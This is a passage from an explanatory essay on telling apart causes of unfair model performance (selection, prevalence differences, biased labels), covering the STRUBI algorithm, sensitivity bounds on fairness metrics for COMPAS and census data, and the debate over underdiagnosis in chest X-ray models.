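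A poorly fitted model can also make the causes harder to tell apart. In the income task, scores for the smallest group (8,910 people, labelled "Other") were calibrated differently from those for the other groups. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the shared model fitted this group poorly because the group was so small.

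A T_1 of zero can also be misleading. Suppose a poorly trained model in the covariate-shift clinic flags only high readings in both groups. Its error rate rises from 19% to 25% in group 0 and from 16% to 20% in group 1, but T_1 is still zero after controlling for the reading. This shows only that the groups' readings account for the gap. Equal calibration can mislead too, because a model that ignored the reading and gave everyone their group's average risk would satisfy it.

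Selection is harder to detect. In the file with three histories, controlling for the label reduces the gap to zero, which suggests the gap exists because the disease is rarer in group 1. But if half of the ill patients are missing, the full population has no gap.

The method also stops working when the inputs reveal the group. Nearly everyone with a given input then belongs to the same group, so there is almost nobody from another group to compare them with, and controlling for the inputs gives zero whatever the causal graph is. Chest X-rays, for example, reveal the patient's sex almost perfectly.

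### Comparing several places

Records from other places may help. Suppose that several cities have clinics like this one, that each city has equally many members of both groups, and that only the share of group 1's ill members who get an appointment varies:

| Ill members of group 1 who reach the clinic | Group 1's share of the file | Recorded prevalence in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.0% | 41.0% |
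| Half | 44.3% | 25.8% |
| A quarter | 40.9% | 14.8% |

The disease rate and group 1's share of the file fall together because the same barrier lowers both. If the disease were simply rarer in some cities, we would not expect group 1's share to fall with the disease rate.

Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026) build the STRUBI algorithm on this idea in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*. They define a variable's mechanism as its distribution given its direct causes, and assume that in the real world mechanisms change independently from place to place. So when the observed mechanisms of several variables change together, an unobserved factor must link them.

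The pattern of changes depends on the kind of factor. If a hidden common cause changes, the observed mechanisms of its direct effects change. If the rule for entering the dataset changes, the mechanisms of all the variables that influence selection change, including those that influence it only indirectly. STRUBI uses this difference as follows:

1. It takes a causal graph of the observed variables, which the analyst supplies or another algorithm learns from the data.
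2. For each variable and each pair of places, it tests whether the mechanism differs.
3. It groups variables whose mechanisms tend to change between the same places, using a measure of agreement called adjusted mutual information. If the average agreement in a set is below 0.1, it labels the set unbiased.
4. For each remaining set, it divides the number of variables in the set by the number in the set plus all their observed causes, direct or indirect. A ratio of at least 0.6 indicates selection, and a lower one indicates a hidden common cause.

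In simulations with 3 to 13 variables and twice as many places as variables, STRUBI clearly outperformed five other methods, and it did almost as well with a learned graph as with the true one. The simulated selection was severe, since only the top 15% of cases by some hidden variable entered the data. Nanavati and colleagues also used measurements of 11 molecules in human immune cells. They removed one molecule from the data to create a hidden common cause. To create selection, they kept only the cells where the molecule was most abundant and then removed it. STRUBI identified the type of bias correctly both times and found six of the eight variables that influenced selection.

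The method assumes that the graph has no loops, that any one mechanism stays the same between most pairs of places, and that there are many places with plenty of data in each. Its main theorem covers a single hidden factor. The method does not handle label errors, so it could not identify the third history.

STRUBI can also mistake a hidden common cause for selection, which matters for fairness because the graphs there are usually small. Suppose that neighbourhood affects both group membership and disease, and that neither has any other observed cause. Their mechanisms would then change together and the ratio in step 4 would be 1, so STRUBI would report selection. Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They choose selection because it needs fewer arrows, but the simpler graph may be wrong.

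### Evidence from outside the records

A developer who can collect new information has more reliable options. Each of these would help with the file:

- **Population counts.** If a census finds 795 members of group 1 in the district, nobody is missing. If it finds 1,000, the clinic has not seen 205 of them. The count doesn't reveal their health, so the true prevalence could be anywhere from 20.5% to 41%.
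- **Following up the unselected.** The clinic could test ten of the 205 at random. Under the second history all ten would be ill. If the missing people were like those in the file, only two or three would be.
- **Relabelling a sample.** Under the third history, 30% of the middle readers recorded as well are really ill. If doctors carefully rediagnosed a random 20 of them, the chance of finding no missed cases would be below one in a thousand. The new diagnosis must not share the fault of the old one.

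Surveys can also help show whether labels are biased when nobody can relabel the records. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) discusses models that use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. It cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. This is strong evidence that arrests are a biased label for drug crime, if people of both races answer the surveys equally honestly. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests, so the same label can be badly biased for some offences and fairly sound for others.

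Partial information about people who were not selected is also useful. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a bank still has the applications it refused, so it can check demographic parity among all its applicants.

### Bounding the damage

Sometimes none of this evidence is available, but the developer can still limit the harm. In the file, high readers have a risk of at least 0.818 under every history and low readers a risk of at most 0.1, so the clinic should flag the first group and not the second. Only the middle readers are in doubt. Flagging them causes 30 extra mistakes if the disease is really rarer, and not flagging them causes 60 if half of the ill are missing. If those were the only two possibilities, flagging would lead to fewer mistakes on average whenever the chance that patients are missing exceeded one in three. That threshold is lower if missing an illness is worse than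 raising a false alarm.

Auditors can reason about fairness metrics in the same way, by assuming a certain amount of bias and working out the most extreme values that a metric could have. In the clinic whose doctors missed a quarter of group 1's cases, the predictor flags 200 people in that group, of whom 135 have a diagnosis. Suppose an auditor assumes that 102.5 cases went undiagnosed but doesn't know which. If h of them are among the people flagged, then

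true positive rate = (135 + h) / 410

Only 65 of the people flagged have no diagnosis, so h lies between 0 and 65 and group 1's rate between 0.329 and 0.488 (it is actually 0.439). Group 0's rate is 0.878, so the auditor can be sure that group 1 is worse off without knowing who the undiagnosed patients are. Precision is less certain and could be anywhere from 0.675 to 1.

Fogliato and colleagues derived such bounds for models of reoffending. They assume that there are no false arrests and the records of Black defendants are correct, so the only errors are in the records of white defendants who reoffended without being caught. They admit that both assumptions are implausible and made to simplify the presentation, and they show how to drop the second.

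In the Broward County data on COMPAS, Black defendants have a higher recorded rate of reoffending than white defendants, which is a popular explanation for the racial gaps in false positive and false negative rates. The true rates of reoffending would be equal if another 12 in every 100 white defendants had reoffended without an arrest. Each gap would then be wider than recorded for most ways of dividing these uncaught reoffenders between high and low scores. However many uncaught white reoffenders there were, at least one of the two gaps would be at least as wide as recorded.

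Other conclusions about COMPAS are less robust. On the recorded data, the score ranks both groups about equally well (AUC of about 0.69). If 5 in every 100 white defendants were uncaught reoffenders, the AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and with 12 in every 100, from 0.51 to 0.84. COMPAS also passes a standard test of equal calibration, but it would fail if 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had reoffended without being caught. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be uncaught, 30 would be enough to make it fail.

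Bounds can also cast doubt on apparent unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues trained a model on Pennsylvania sentencing records that seemed to overstate white offenders' risk of reoffending. If just 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, the model could be equally calibrated across racial groups on true reoffending.

Fawkes and colleagues automated this kind of calculation. The analyst draws a causal graph and states how much bias to allow, and a solver finds the highest and lowest values of the metric among all causal models that fit the data. The method needs data only on the group, the decision and the recorded label. They applied it to the three kinds of bias they had found throughout the benchmark datasets: proxy labels, selection, and institutional policies that change the outcome.

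In one sensitivity analysis of a model trained to have equal error rates on the Adult census data, up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing. The upper bound on the gap in error rates was the largest value the metric can take, so a test result showing equal error rates would not rule out a true gap of any size. This is a worst case on one dataset. In similar census data on income and sex, the disadvantaged group's positive labels make up less than 4% of all labels, so errors in 5% of the labels could change every one of them. In the baseline clinic, where the groups are large and the disease is common, group 1's true positive rate would still have to be at least 0.706 if 5% of all labels were wrong.

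Across all the datasets and three types of model, the metrics differed in how quickly their bounds widened:

- Demographic parity was the most robust, because it doesn't use labels.
- False positive and false negative rates, taken separately, came next.
- Equal error rates were more fragile, because the metric takes the larger of the two gaps.
- Predictive parity, which compares precision, was the most fragile.

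This ranking should not decide which criterion to use. In the label-shift clinic, demographic parity would be the easiest criterion to verify but the wrong one to enforce. Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible, then add more one at a time to see which ones produce the conclusion.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

The same difficulty arises in a dispute over medical imaging. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, totaling 707,626 images of 129,819 patients. The networks predicted labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, including a "no finding" label for images with no sign of disease. The paper's underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded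 disease whom the model labels "no finding".

In the largest collection, MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. In one of the other collections, the worst rates were among men and patients over 80, possibly because of small samples.

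They also measured overdiagnosis, the share of patients without a recorded disease whom a model flags as ill. The groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. Random error would have raised both rates, so they concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing patients in those groups.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not support a conclusion about the algorithm. They named three plausible causes that call for different remedies. The collections contain different numbers of people from each group, the diseases are more common in some groups than in others, and doctors may have underdiagnosed some groups in the original records.

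Differences in prevalence matter because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single threshold for everyone. Depending on race, 7% to 9% of women over 40 in the CheXpert collection had the label "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A higher underdiagnosis rate among young patients is therefore expected, and reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds could correct it. If the labels are biased, Bernhardt and colleagues see relabelling as the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

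The clinics support their main point. The table gives the best group-aware predictor's rates, measured against the recorded labels:

| Records | Underdiagnosis rate | Overdiagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.122 | 0.237 |
| Group 1, lower readings, accurate records | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Group 1, disease really rarer | 0.561 | 0.034 |
| Group 1, half of the ill patients missing | 0.561 | 0.034 |
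| Group 1, a quarter of cases undiagnosed | 0.561 | 0.094 |

Group 1 has higher underdiagnosis and lower overdiagnosis than group 0 in every row. The pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found rules out random error, but it can arise from accurate records, selection or faulty labels.

Bernhardt and colleagues also argue that random splitting makes the results hard to interpret, because the test labels share the bias of the training labels. An unfair model might show no gap, and a fair model might show one. In the clinics, this seemed to depend on the kind of error. The gap in underdiagnosis disappeared from the recorded labels when doctors mostly missed faint cases, but remained fully visible when they missed a quarter of cases at every reading.

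A fair model tested on such labels would show a different gap from the one in the study. In the clinic with a quarter of cases undiagnosed, the right rule has the same recorded underdiagnosis rate in both groups but a higher overdiagnosis rate in group 1 (0.332, against 0.237 in the other group). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less overdiagnosis in the disadvantaged groups, so fair models and missed diagnoses alone are unlikely to have produced their results.

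The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accept that their labels "may already contain the same bias" and that nobody had checked how well the labelling software works for different groups. They also think the disparities probably originate in the data. Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models are fair, and they add that the software's "no finding" label agreed only moderately with radiologists in CheXpert (an F1 score of 0.76).

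The remaining disagreement is about what to do. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to separate thresholds for each group because small groups provide too little data to set them, the number of combined groups grows quickly, and equalising error rates may require making predictions worse for some patients. These objections apply whatever the cause, but how much separate thresholds help depends on the cause.

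The journal published a second comment on the study, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), and a reply to Bernhardt and colleagues also appeared. Later researchers still use the same measure. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR, with the overdiagnosis gap again in the opposite direction. Disease is much more common in old age, so prevalence alone could produce a large gap like this.

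Controlled evaluation is unlikely to identify the cause, because the images reveal age, sex and race too well. A more promising approach would be to have radiologists who don't know the patient's group reread a random sample of images from each group, including images labelled "no finding". If they found more missed disease among young Black women than among older white women, for example, the labels would be at least part of the cause. If they found no difference, researchers would still need referral records to learn whether the disease is rarer in one group or that group's ill members are less likely to get an X-ray.
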